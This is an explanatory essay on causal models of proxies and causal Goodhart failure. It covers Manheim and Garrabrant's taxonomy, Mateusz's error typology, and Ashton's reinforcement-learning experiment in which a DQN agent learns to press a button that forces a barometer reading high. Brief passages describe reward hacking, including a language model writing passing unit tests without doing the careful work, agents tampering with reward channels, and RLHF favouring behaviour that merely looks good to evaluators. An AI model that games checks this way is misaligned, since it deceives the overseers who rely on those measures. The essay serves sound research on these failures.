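# Structural causal models of proxies and causal Goodhart failure

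## Causal models, goals and proxies

A proxy is a quantity that people optimize because they cannot optimize what they want directly. A central bank wants low inflation and steers the money supply. A chatbot developer wants good answers and trains the model towards a score that predicts which answers people will prefer. Both rely on the goal following the proxy, and quite often it does. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, want to know when it doesn't. One of their tools is the causal graph, a diagram that shows the goal, the proxy and the available actions as points, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here, G is the goal and M, for measure, is the proxy.

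The worry comes from monetary economics. In the early 1970s several central banks, including the United Kingdom's, began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to pick whichever monetary aggregate (a way of counting the money in an economy) had so far shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In July of that year the British economist Charles Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." He meant this as a throwaway line. In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), he found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the aggregates the banks had chosen. Marilyn Strathern supplied the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good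 measure", in 1997.

Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularities Goodhart had in mind may be genuine and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, apply the law beyond banking, to prediction models that are trained on unmanipulated data and then used to score people who can, at a cost, alter their own inputs.

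Goodhart's law does not specify a mechanism, and more than one could produce the collapse it describes. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four. The causal one arises when someone acts on a system instead of selecting from what it already offers. They add that all four matter more as the proxy is optimized more powerfully, which makes them especially pressing for AI.

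### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, write the equations as

Xᵢ = gᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ, meaning the other variables that directly determine it, Uᵢ is noise that covers everything the model leaves out, and gᵢ can be any function. To run the model, draw a value for every noise term and then compute the variables in order, causes before effects. The equals sign works in one direction only. If an equation computes wet pavement from rain, hosing down the pavement does not change the rain.

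The equations determine the graph, which has an arrow into each variable from each of its parents. If a chain of arrows leads from X to Y, then X is an ancestor of Y and Y is a descendant of X. A variable partway along a chain from an action to the goal is a mediator. A variable with chains to both the goal and the proxy is a common cause of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the approach to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s; most of the current notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

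Structural causal models usually assume that the graph has no loops and that the noise terms are independent of one another. The second assumption is stronger than it looks, because it requires that the graph leave out no common cause of its variables. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that omitting a common cause makes the noise terms of the variables it affects dependent. This is a real risk with proxies, because whatever produces both good results and good scores is often unrecorded.

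### Selection and intervention

Suppose a film director needs tall extras but has no tape measure, and people are playing basketball in a nearby park. Height helps in basketball, so the director hires the best players and gets a tall crowd. A short person notices the same correlation and practises every evening, hoping to grow. This second plan is an example from *New paper* (2018), a summary of Manheim and Garrabrant's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. Both people rely on the correlation between height and basketball skill (M), but the director selects people whose M is already high, while the short person intervenes, changing M from outside.

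Let G be height and M be skill, both in standard deviations from the average, and suppose (the figure is invented) that they have a correlation of one half. A model that fits is

G = U_G,  M = ½G + U_M

with bell-curve noise, scaled so that G and M each have variance 1. The director's question concerns

E[G | M = m],

the average height of those players whose skill happens to be m. In this model it equals m/2. Players two standard deviations above average in skill are, on average, one standard deviation above average in height. Some of the apparent promise evaporates, because great players are partly just great players, but a more skilled group is still a taller group. The short person's question concerns a different quantity,

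E[G | do(M = m)],

the average height if somebody set everyone's skill to m. Questions of this kind, in the account of *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the main causal frameworks, ask what would happen if an action applied to the whole population, without conditioning on what actually occurred. To compute the answer, replace the equation for M with M := m and leave every other equation alone. Height still comes from G = U_G. Its average is 0, whatever m is.

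### Hard and soft interventions

The operation do(M = m) is a hard intervention. It overrides everything that used to determine M, and in the graph it deletes all the arrows into M. This describes typing a false number into a spreadsheet fairly well, but it describes basketball practice poorly, because practice adds to a player's skill without removing the advantage of being tall.

Practice is a soft intervention. After a hard intervention, a variable depends only on the intervention and its own noise, while after a soft one it also depends on its original parents (*Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning*, 2019). The simplest soft intervention adds a constant. *Near-Optimal Multi-Perturbation Experimental Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2021) gives the example of gene knockdown, which reduces a gene's activity without eliminating it, and whatever regulated the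 gene before still does.

With a push of size w, the skill equation becomes

M = ½G + w + U_M.

The soft intervention raises average skill by w but leaves average height unchanged, so for the short person's purpose it is as useless as the hard one. Under do(M = m), everyone has the same skill, so skill no longer carries any information about height. A uniform push instead leaves the correlation between M and G unchanged, and taller players still tend to be more skilled. But E[G | M = m] is now (m − w)/2, so a given skill indicates a shorter player than before. Anyone who checked only the correlation would conclude that the proxy still worked as before.

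The correlation also falls if some players practise far more than others for reasons unrelated to height. If the push varies between players with variance 3, the correlation drops from one half to one quarter. The director is then worse off too, despite never having intervened on anything.

All this bears on how to define failure. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a Goodhart effect when optimization makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. The uniform push shows that the correlation can survive while the goal stays where it was, so a definition in terms of the goal is safer. Mateusz, in *Goodhart typology via structure, function, and randomness*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, supplies one. Somebody changes the proxy, expecting the goal to change as a naive extrapolation from past data would suggest, and the goal falls short. (Mateusz also requires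 that, on learning this, they can see they should have intervened differently.) Causal Goodhart failure, then, means that intervening to raise the proxy fails to raise the goal as their past correlation suggested. For a proxy moved by hard intervention from m₀ to m₁, the correlation suggests a gain of

E[G | M = m₁] − E[G | M = m₀]

and the actual gain is

E[G | do(M = m₁)] − E[G | do(M = m₀)].

The failure is the amount by which the second quantity falls short of the first. This shortfall can be partial or total, and the second quantity can be negative.

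### Three positions for a proxy

Whether there is a shortfall depends first on the proxy's causal position relative to the goal. The proxy can be downstream of the goal, as a measurement is, or upstream, as a mediator between an action A and the goal. It can also be confounded with the goal, when the two share a cause C and neither affects the other. The table gives the equations for each position on one line, with the noise scaled so that M and G always have variance 1. The action A is zero in all past data.

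| Position | Graph | Equations | E[G \| M = m] | E[G \| do(M = m)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream | G → M | G = U_G, M = ½G + U_M | m/2 | 0 |
| Upstream, mediator | A → M → G | M = A + U_M, G = ½M + U_G | m/2 | m/2 |
| Confounded | M ← C → G | C = U_C, M = √½ C + U_M, G = √½ C + U_G | m/2 | 0 |

As the fourth column shows, the three models give M and G the same joint distribution with these numbers, so no amount of past data on M and G alone can distinguish them. Telling them apart requires an experiment, measurements of other variables, or an understanding of how M and G are generated.

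Basketball skill is downstream of height, the goal it stands in for. The money supply was supposed to be a mediator, an intermediate variable that a central bank could manage to control inflation. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a paper on AI agents that satisfy a check without doing the work behind it, gives an example of a confounded proxy. Code that comes with unit tests (small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as it should) tends to be correct, because careful development produces both the tests and correct code. A language model told to add unit tests can write tests that pass while skipping the careful development.

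An optimizer seldom performs do(M = m), so we can't conclude that mediators are safe to push and the other two kinds of proxy are not. According to MIRI's summary, when the goal causes the proxy, or both have a common cause, raising the proxy fails to raise the goal if the increase comes about "through some mechanism that does not involve" the goal. Many mechanisms do involve it. In the downstream model, suppose the action enters the first equation, so that G = A + U_G. Each unit of A then raises the goal by one and the proxy by a half, so pursuing the proxy works even though it is still downstream of the goal. In the confounded model, an action that raises C raises both M and G.

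The mediator can also fail as a proxy in the opposite way. Suppose the action A also harms the goal G along a side path, a causal path that does not pass through the proxy M, so that G = ½M − A + U_G. One unit of A raises M by one unit, which raises G by half a unit, but it also lowers G by one unit along the side path. G therefore falls by half a unit, even though the proxy rises and is a real cause of the goal.

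The quantities to compare are the expected proxy, E[M | do(A = a)], and the expected goal, E[G | do(A = a)], across the actions an optimizer can take. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about policies, or rules for choosing actions. A positive correlation between proxy and goal in some reference data does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy also has the highest expected goal. It does not establish that the policy falls short either, and some proxies remain good guides to the goal under heavy optimization. The same comparison applies whether the optimizer is a person, a firm or a learning algorithm. Causal influence diagrams add the optimizer's decisions and utility to the graph.

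## The first diagrams: Manheim and Garrabrant's three cases and later lists

Manheim and Garrabrant call whoever does the optimizing the regulator. The regulator wants to raise a goal but can observe only a metric (their word for the proxy), so it optimizes the metric. This can break the relationship between metric and goal in four ways. In regressional Goodhart, the regulator selects for a high metric and so also selects for the noise that separates it from the goal. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship does not hold, such as winds so strong that the gauges read too low. In causal Goodhart, the regulator breaks the relationship by acting on the system, as when windmills slow the wind that their builders had measured. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent whose goals differ from the regulator's breaks it.

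Selection alone is enough to produce the regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart failure. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional kind as unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact metric also selects for its noise. The effect of the causal kind depends on where in the graph the regulator intervenes.

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant draw three diagrams of causal Goodhart. The regulator intervenes on a shared cause of the goal and the metric, on an intermediary between them, or on the metric itself. A small model helps in working out the consequences. Let X, U and V be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

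G = X + U,  M = X + V.

To adapt one of their examples, M could be a student's mark in a mock exam, G the mark in the real exam, and X general skill at taking exams, which affects both marks. U covers everything else that affects the real mark, and V everything else that affects the mock mark. M has variance 2 and its covariance with G is 1, so if we observe M one unit higher, we expect G to be half a unit higher. On average, half of the extra unit in M comes from X and half from V, which affects only M.

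Suppose a teacher sets X, the shared cause, to the same value x for every student. The equations become G = x + U and M = x + V. Raising x by one raises both marks by one, so G gains twice as much as we would have predicted from the old data for that rise in M. If x is above 0, the class as a whole does better than before. But G and M are now uncorrelated, because X is the same for every student and U and V are independent, so the mock exam no longer predicts who will do well.

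By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, the lost correlation makes this a Goodhart effect, though they grant that the overall outcome need not be worse. They worry about further optimization. Suppose a college admits students with a mock mark of 2, who used to average 1 in the real exam. If the teacher fixes X at ½ for everyone, the class average in the real exam rises from 0 to ½, but the average among the students the college admits falls from 1 to ½, because a high mock mark now reflects only V.

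The word "sets" matters here because a uniform push to everyone's X, like the one to basketball skill, would leave the correlation at one half. Manheim and Garrabrant expect the correlation between two tests to fall after a teacher trains general test-taking skill, but it will fall only if the training brings students closer together in X. If the most skilled students gain the most, the correlation will rise.

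Their second diagram is instead a chain from the goal through X to the metric. What a student has learned (G) determines the student's exam answers (X), which determine the grade (M). A teacher who hands out the answers overrides X. Grades rise without students learning anything, and the correlation between learning and grades disappears. Manheim and Garrabrant write that such an intervention "does not necessarily affect the Goal at all". The diagram supports the stronger claim that an intervention on X alone cannot affect the goal, because the arrows lead away from the goal.

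In metric manipulation, the third case, the teacher changes the grades directly. This cuts the metric off from everything upstream, so how the goal relates to X makes no difference. If the teacher changes only some of the grades, the metric loses only part of its usefulness. For instance, replacing a fifth of the grades with numbers drawn at random from the same distribution would reduce their correlation with the goal from 0.5 to 0.4.

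Handing out answers does as little for the goal as changing grades. But if the teacher only changes the grades, the exam papers still reflect what the students learned, and an inspector could have them marked again. Re-marking wouldn't help if the teacher had handed out the answers, because the papers would be no better a measure of learning than the grades.

The table compares the cases. The averages hold if the regulator moves the variable one unit above its old average and, in the chain, each unit of X adds one unit to M.

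| Where the regulator acts | Change in average metric | Change in average goal | Correlation if everyone gets the same value | Correlation if everyone gets one unit more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | +1 | +1 | Gone | Unchanged |
| Intermediary, goal → X → metric | +1 | 0 | Gone | Unchanged |
| Metric | +1 | 0 | Gone | Unchanged |

Only the third column shows which intervention was useful. Even a regulator who perfectly tracks the correlation between metric and goal learns how blunt the intervention was, but not whether it helped.

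### A metric that causes the goal

None of the three diagrams has an arrow from the metric to the goal. This gap matters because a central bank that steers the money supply to control inflation relies on that arrow. Manheim and Garrabrant do include it elsewhere, under non-causal Goodhart effects, where the regulator misreads the graph but only selects. For example, height above the ground affects wind speed, so someone who wants wind can use height as the metric. Other causes of wind speed act as extra noise. They make regressional Goodhart worse or, if their distribution differs from what the regulator assumed, produce extremal Goodhart.

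The obvious explanation for the gap is that if the metric causes the goal, raising the metric ought to raise the goal, and often it does. *Constructing Goodhart* describes a nail factory whose output has an economic value that depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. The number of nails, as one cause of that value, is a fine proxy for deciding how many machines to run, because the number of machines affects the value only through the number of nails.

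Suppose the manager uses the same proxy to decide how much steel goes into each nail. Using less steel produces more nails, but they are smaller and weaker. The manager's choice now also affects the goal through a path that bypasses the count, so the value can fall while the count rises. Manheim and Garrabrant would treat size and strength as causes of the goal that the regulator had ignored, and so as noise. That is accurate as long as the regulator only selects. Once the regulator's action changes an ignored cause together with the metric, that cause is no longer noise, and none of their three causal diagrams covers the resulting failure.

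They do cover the corresponding problem on the metric's side, as a form of adversarial Goodhart. In the (possibly apocryphal) story of the cobra effect, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Breeding was a cause of the metric that the authorities had not considered. V is such a cause in the exam model. A student who gets hold of the mock questions raises V, and with it M, while G stays the same. If such a cause was constant in all past data, no analysis of those data could have revealed it.

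### Parents, children and siblings

A later list uses family-tree terms to sort proxies by their relation to the goal instead of by where the regulator acts. It is part of the causal-diagram framework that Mateusz builds on.

Child, parent and sibling proxies are other names for downstream, upstream and confounded proxies. A test for a few common contaminants is a child of water quality, and it misleads when the water contains a contaminant it doesn't cover. Money is a parent of happiness, but at some point more money stops adding happiness, and by then the person pursuing it may have given up free time and friendships. A hiring test score is a sibling of good work because skill produces both, and the score stops being useful if the questions leak.

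The list adds a fourth kind, the disconnected proxy, which has no usable causal relation to the goal. The standard joke example is the number of pirates, which has fallen over two centuries while the world has warmed. More plausible cases come from searching through data. An official who tests a thousand irrelevant variables against economic growth, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, should expect about fifty to look related. Such a proxy is worse than a sibling proxy, because selecting cases with a high value of a sibling proxy still brings some gain in the goal, while a chance correlation will probably be absent from the next batch of cases, even if nobody has intervened.

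A proxy's position alone does not determine whether it is safe to optimize, so a designer also needs to know where the optimizer will act. Manheim and Garrabrant's diagrams show this but omit the parent position. The family tree includes that position but does not specify where the optimizer acts.

Family terms such as "parent" and "child" also presuppose a graph without loops. The 2026 talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* instead uses dynamic causal models of feedback systems to examine whether improvements in a surrogate will keep improving the target as optimization increases. Its example is the Watt governor, which adjusts an engine's steam supply in response to the engine's speed. Supply and speed affect each other, so each is both parent and child of the other unless the diagram has a separate copy of each variable for every moment.

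Both lists also omit what the optimizer can observe. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) include it in *On the strength of goodhart's law*. They conclude that a model that learns on a causal structure without taking that structure into account ends up with a metric misaligned with the true goal. They distinguish three structures: the classic confounding factor, a cascade adapted from earlier work, and a new structure they call "mirror confounding". Each contains a goal, a metric and covariates, which are the inputs the model learns from. Some also contain hidden variables.

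The exam model illustrates why the covariates matter. Suppose a learning algorithm has to predict mock marks and can observe V, for example whether a student saw the questions in advance, but not X. Its predictions will have a correlation of about 0.71 with M and none with G. If it could observe X but not V, it would predict M equally well, and its predictions would also have a correlation of about 0.71 with G. The goal, the metric and the arrows between the variables are the same in both cases.

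### Errors of structure, function and randomness

Mateusz classifies the mistakes an agent can make, rather than proxies or interventions. The agent chooses an intervention that affects a target, which in turn affects a measure of the target. To choose, the agent has to learn a causal diagram: first the arrows, then the function that computes each variable from its parents, then the distribution of the noise. It can make a mistake in learning any of these.

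A structural error is a mistake about which variables exist or which arrows connect them. One of Mateusz's examples is Alzheimer's disease. Researchers long suspected that amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain, contribute to the disease, and developed drugs against them. If the plaques are only a symptom, a drug could remove them without changing the disease. In the exam model, the equivalent error would be believing that mock marks cause real ones.

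With a functional error, the arrows are right but an equation is wrong. Suppose that exam skill eventually becomes a distraction, so that the true equation for the real mark is

G = X − ¼X² + U.

If X and the noise follow bell curves, the correlation between M and G in past data is 0.49 instead of 0.50, too small a difference to notice. If a teacher sets X to 2, the average real mark is 1. Setting X to 4 lowers it to 0, and setting X to 6 lowers it to −3, while the average mock mark rises from 2 to 4 to 6. The teacher is acting on a real cause of the goal, as one would under the shared-cause diagram, but still does harm by setting X too high.

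Errors about randomness are sometimes harmless. If U averages −1 when the teacher thought it averaged 0, every real mark is one unit lower than expected, but the best choice of X is the same. The errors become serious when the noise affects what an action is worth. If G = UX, a teacher who believes that U averages 1, when it actually averages −1, will push X in the wrong direction. Errors about the shape of the distribution can matter too. Mateusz mentions people who prepare badly for very severe accidents because they assume these are rarer than they are. The shape can also matter under pure selection. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case with heavy-tailed error in which the goal falls towards its minimum as the proxy rises.

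Mateusz also distinguishes reasons for the error. The agent may have learned the wrong diagram, learned a correct one that had become outdated by the time of the intervention, or failed to foresee how the intervention itself would disrupt it (a "non-interference failure").

The categories can overlap. Mateusz treats the old belief that a little alcohol is good for health as a functional error, since researchers had drawn a U-shaped curve where the true one is flatter. But the U shape appeared because many people who don't drink have a history of alcohol abuse, which affects both their present drinking and their health. The researchers got the curve wrong because they had left this shared cause out of their causal graph.

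The four older kinds also don't fit easily into this scheme. Causal Goodhart becomes a structural error, extremal Goodhart a functional one, and adversarial Goodhart a case where the environment has changed between learning and intervention. Regressional Goodhart is the hardest to fit. Mateusz represents it as an intervention that affects the measure both directly and through the target, but regressional Goodhart needs no intervention. In the exam model, selecting students with a mock mark of 2 gives a group whose average V is 1, without anyone changing V. Adding an arrow from the intervention to the measure implies that the intervention produced the noise, when the students were only selected for it. If nobody produced the noise, a college that relies on those marks is using the best information it has.

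### Does causal Goodhart require a mistake?

The two accounts contradict each other on whether causal Goodhart requires misunderstanding. Manheim and Garrabrant write that it "does not require any uncertainty", nor any incorrect understanding of the relationships, because the regulator's action is enough to induce it. Later in the same paper, they attribute it to mistaken or missing understanding, or to "simple lack of foresight", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim. Mateusz holds that "All Goodhart problems stem from misunderstanding the causal relationships" between intervention, target and measure. On this view, someone who knew all the relevant facts could in principle infer the best intervention, so problems arise only from ignorance and limited computation.

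Suppose a teacher who knows the original exam model exactly and wants high real marks sets X to 3 for the whole class. As the teacher expected, the correlation between the exams vanishes and the real marks average 3. Manheim and Garrabrant are right that the correlation collapsed without any false belief. But this is not a Goodhart failure by Mateusz's definition, which requires that the result disappoint the agent and that the agent then see a better choice.

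Alternatively, the teacher could write a 10 on every mock paper, but the real marks would still average 0. A teacher who thought that mock marks cause real ones would make a structural error and expect an average of 5. A teacher who knows the equations expects 0 and so has no reason to do it. This supports Mateusz, but almost trivially, because a person who wants G, knows what every action does to G and can do the sums will choose the action that is best for G.

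Much of the dispute is therefore about what the word means. Manheim and Garrabrant use it for a lost correlation, and Mateusz uses it for a disappointed expectation. Neither is quite the same as the goal falling short of what past data suggested. When a teacher writes a 10 on every mock paper, the shortfall is 5 regardless of what the teacher believes.

A substantive issue remains when the optimizer and the person who wants the goal are different people. Suppose a school pays a tutor according to mock marks, because the real ones arrive too late. The tutor understands the model perfectly and spends a little time on general skill, which raises X by 1, and much more on leaking questions, which raises V by 3. Mock marks rise by 4 and real marks by 1, although the old correlation predicted that real marks would rise by 2. The tutor made no mistake, because he wanted high mock marks and got them.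 The school may not have made one either if it foresaw all this and had no better measure to pay for, since a gain of 1 is still better than nothing.

Mateusz could reply that a school with no better option has not suffered a Goodhart failure. That reply preserves the universal claim only by excluding a case where the goal falls short of the prediction and everyone involved understands why.

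## A barometer the agent can press: setting a measurement by hand

The tutor understood the exam model and benefited from it, but an optimizer can also harm itself by ruining a proxy. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a small test of this for reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

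A dog in a Scottish house wants a walk and has to decide whether to wear its coat. The weather on the walk depends on the air pressure just before it, which the dog can't see. It can see a barometer, though, and the barometer has a button that makes it read high in the next period, whatever the pressure. With P for pressure, B for the barometer reading, W for weather and A for the dog's action, the arrows are

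Pₜ → Bₜ,  Pₜ → Wₜ₊₁,  Aₜ₋₁ → Bₜ

and, in one version, Pₜ₋₁ → Pₜ. The reading is therefore a confounded proxy for the coming weather, with pressure as the shared cause. Pressing the button is a hard intervention on the reading, and Ashton classes it as metric manipulation in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense.

In the simplest version, pressure is high or low with equal probability in each period, independently of the past. An untouched barometer matches the pressure with probability 0.9. Sun follows high pressure and rain follows low pressure, each with probability 0.9. The dog gets a reward of 8 for walking in the sun without a coat, 4 for walking in the rain with one, and −8 for the wrong choice in either weather. It gets −1 for each period it spends indoors, whether waiting or pressing the barometer. Leaving the house ends the episode.

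If the barometer reads high without being pressed, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so going out without a coat earns 5.12 on average. After a low reading, the dog's best option if it leaves at once is to wear the coat, which earns 1.84 on average. After a press, the barometer always reads high, so the reading carries no information about pressure. The chance of sun is then 0.5, and going out without a coat earns nothing on average.

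### What the two algorithms learned

Ashton tested two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, with the default settings of Stable-Baselines3, a free software library. Each algorithm trained ten times with the pressure visible, as a baseline, and ten times with it hidden. A2C had 20,000 training episodes per run, and DQN, which learns less efficiently, had 100,000. Ashton then evaluated the learned strategies over 10,000 episodes.

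When the pressure was visible, DQN learned in all ten runs to wait for high pressure and then leave without a coat, which is the best strategy. A2C learned the same strategy in seven runs. In the other three, it learned to leave at once and use the barometer to decide whether to take a coat, which lowered its average reward to 4.80, compared with 5.39 for DQN.

With the pressure hidden, the two algorithms separated completely. The middle column below follows from the probabilities and rewards above, without discounting.

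| Strategy, pressure hidden | Calculated average reward | Ashton's result |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a high reading, then leave without a coat | 4.12 | 4.15, A2C in ten runs of ten |
| Leave at once, choosing the coat by the reading | 3.48 | No run |
| Press if the reading is low, then leave without a coat | 2.06 | 2.05, DQN in ten runs of ten |

The DQN dog would have done better with no button at all.

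In a second experiment, pressure was autocorrelated, staying the same from one period to the next with probability 0.75. The current weather was therefore evidence about the current pressure, and all ten A2C runs used it. The dog chose its coat by the barometer, except that it waited a period if the reading was low and the weather fine, and it earned 3.58 on average. Eight DQN runs kept the old pressing strategy, and the other two pressed unless the reading and the weather were both good. DQN averaged 0.87.

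Pressing is worse here because low pressure tends to last. After a low reading and a press, the chance that the pressure is high is 0.30, and the chance of sun is 0.34. The dog leaves its coat at home, and it gets rained on about two times in three.

### Why the button looked worth pressing

Ashton suggests two related causes. DQN stores its past steps and learns from random batches of them, a technique called experience replay. The stored steps do not include the previous action, so the good walks that followed genuine high readings get mixed with the disappointing ones that followed a press. DQN is also an off-policy method, so it estimates the value of the best policy while following another. A2C is on-policy and learns only from what its current policy does, so if that policy never presses, the high readings it learns from must be genuine.

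The baseline runs suggest that replay and off-policy learning are not enough to cause the failure. DQN used both when the pressure was visible, and it found the best strategy every time. Hiding the pressure changed the information available to the dog. A high reading after a press and a high reading that reflects the actual pressure are then the same observation, so the algorithm has to give them the same value.

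That matters because of how DQN assigns credit. In Stable-Baselines3's source code for DQN, the target for an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action at the next observation. Suppose the dog has so far only waited for honest high readings, and values them correctly at 5.12. Ashton's problem discounts by 0.95 per period, so when the dog tries the button, the target is

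−1 + 0.95 × 5.12 = 3.86.

Waiting is worth only 2.73, because the next reading may be low again. Pressing and then walking actually earns −1 on average, but this loss lowers the dog's estimate of walking after a high reading, and only indirectly its estimate of pressing. As long as the dog values a high reading above a low one, pressing looks better than waiting, because it always produces a high reading.

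This calculation doesn't require replay or off-policy learning, so an on-policy algorithm that looked one step ahead would make the same mistake. Loch's *The effect of eligibility traces on finding optimal memoryless policies* provides evidence from other problems with hidden states. A one-step version of the on-policy algorithm Sarsa failed to find the best policy on three of four tasks, but it succeeded on all four when each reward also updated the value of the action before the latest one. In the barometer problem, this change would make the reward that follows the walk also update the value of the press.

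A2C has this advantage too. The documentation for Stable-Baselines3's *A2C* gives a default of five steps per update, and with the default settings the algorithm adds up the rewards received within those steps. Unless the five steps end right after a press, the low reward from the wet walk counts against the press. Ashton's comparison therefore can't separate the effect of on-policy learning from that of longer credit assignment, since A2C has both and DQN has neither.

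The one-step calculation still doesn't explain why DQN pressed in all ten runs. Once the dog presses after every low reading, only half of its high readings are genuine, and the true average value of a high reading falls to 2.56. Pressing should then be worth 1.43, less than the 1.84 from putting on the coat. A learner with accurate averages would therefore stop pressing, at least for a while.

The likely reason DQN didn't is that the same source code trains the network with a Huber loss. This limits the influence of large errors, and so pulls an estimate away from the average and towards the more common outcome. Even with half of the readings forced, sun follows 66 per cent of them. If the network can fit each observation separately, its estimate for a high reading settles near 7.5 instead of 2.56. The estimated value of pressing is then about 6, and that of the coat a little under 4. The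 missing record of the press therefore probably created the error, and the loss function prevented training from correcting it.

The most direct test would be to add the last action to what the dog observes. The dog could then value forced and genuine readings separately, and would learn that the best action after a press is to wait for a fresh reading, so pressing wastes a period. Ashton says adding previous states and actions "may solve the problem" but did not run that version. *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* (Loch and Singh, 1998) tried something similar on a small maze where several squares look alike. Adding one past observation raised the average reward per step from 0.024 to 0.112.

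A designer can look for signs of a missing record without knowing which record it is. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) compare two estimates of the same value. The first comes from one-step updates, which assume that the current observation contains everything relevant, and the second comes from the rewards that actually followed. They prove that the two estimates are equal if that assumption holds, and almost always differ in a broad class of problems where it fails. For the dog that waits for honest readings and occasionally presses the button, the one-step estimate for pressing is 3.86 and the estimate from actual rewards is −1. Allen and colleagues also train agents to develop a memory that reduces this difference.

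### How far a toy problem goes

Manheim predicted in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that causal mistakes of this kind would not appear in toy worlds, because designers specify such worlds so well, and would appear only once AI systems were fully deployed. The dog barometer is a counterexample. It has a handful of states and is easy to solve on paper, yet a popular algorithm got it wrong in all twenty runs when the pressure was hidden.

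The experiment is much weaker evidence about how often such errors occur elsewhere. Ashton chose a problem likely to produce the error and deliberately left hidden-variable methods out of the test. One could call the test a straw man, since the dog can't remember what it did a moment ago and few engineers would build such a controller on purpose. Ashton replies that real applications will almost certainly have hidden variables, and that an action's effects may last so long that adding more history does not help. That seems right, and it applies to A2C as well. If the rain came twenty periods after the press, five steps of actual rewards would not connect them, and A2C would have to rely on its estimate of the value of a high reading. Ashton acknowledges that A2C's success may be an artefact of this environment.

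### Learning from someone who sees more

Later work on causality in reinforcement learning has mostly dealt with a different gap in the data from the dog's missing record of its own action. In confounded off-policy learning, the algorithm learns from the behaviour of someone who could see something that is missing from its data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a doctor whose choice of treatment depends partly on an intuition that never enters the chart. If whatever prompted the intuition also affects recovery, estimates of the treatment's effect based on the records will be biased. Over a sequence of decisions, this bias feeds into the estimated value of every earlier step and can grow, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

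If the records contain enough variables to block the non-causal paths between treatment and outcome, an analyst can adjust for those variables. Otherwise, the analyst can assume a limit on how strong the hidden influence is and calculate a range of possible values for the policy. If the range is wide, the analyst needs better data before trusting the policy.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build this kind of caution into DQN. One of their examples is the video game Pong. An expert player hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. A learner that watches the expert but can't see the opponent concludes that centre shots are very good. Their remedy is to assume the worst about whatever the expert did not do. For a single decision, leaving out future rewards, the cautious value of action x in state s is

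P(x | s) · E[Y | s, x] + P(not x | s) · a

where Y is the reward and a is the lowest reward possible. Suppose (these figures are invented) that the expert plays a centre shot 20 per cent of the time and scores with 90 per cent of them, and that a point is worth 1 and a miss 0. The cautious value is 0.18 instead of 0.9, because the data do not reveal what a centre shot would have done on the other 80 per cent of occasions.

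Li and colleagues masked parts of the screen in twelve Atari games and trained agents for a million steps. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert, who saw the whole screen, scores 1, their algorithm averaged 1.04. Three ordinary versions of DQN scored between 0.09 and 0.13. The margin depends partly on stopping at a million steps, since the version that learned from its own play usually began to improve after about three million.

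The guarantee does not solve the dog's problem, because it assumes that the visible state, together with fresh noise at each step, determines what happens next. The barometer violates that assumption, since what a high reading implies depends on the previous action.

### A fooled agent and a fooled designer

Ashton's dog is a fooled agent. Its reward is correct, and nobody else's interests are involved. It presses the barometer because it has learned the wrong value for pressing, and it gets about half the reward it could have had. This case fits Manheim's description of causal Goodhart as "always a mistake of understanding".

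If the dog's owner, who wants it to have pleasant walks, instead rewards it for high readings, pressing becomes the correct choice. A dog that understood the causal graph perfectly would press at every opportunity, and the owner's goal would suffer. This is a case of a fooled designer, although some designers, like the school with the tutor, may foresee the problem. An agent that gains by tampering with its reward channel belongs in the same category. Ashton notes that most reported failures of AI systems are of this kind, in which the system maximizes a metric but misses the programmer's ultimate goal.

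Missing information can produce either failure, depending on who lacks it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour, when those people see only part of what happened. The training then favours whatever looks good to them, even though the agent itself may have seen everything.

In principle, a designer can tell the two cases apart by the agent's reward. A fooled agent gets less reward than it could, so a designer who knows roughly what is achievable can notice the shortfall without measuring anything else. When the designer is fooled, the reward looks excellent, and only a separate measurement of the goal will reveal the problem. The remedies also differ. Giving the dog a memory or a better model of barometers helps if it cares about the weather, but makes it better at finding the button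 if it cares about the reading.

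## Hiring by open-source work: when chasing a downstream proxy improves the goal

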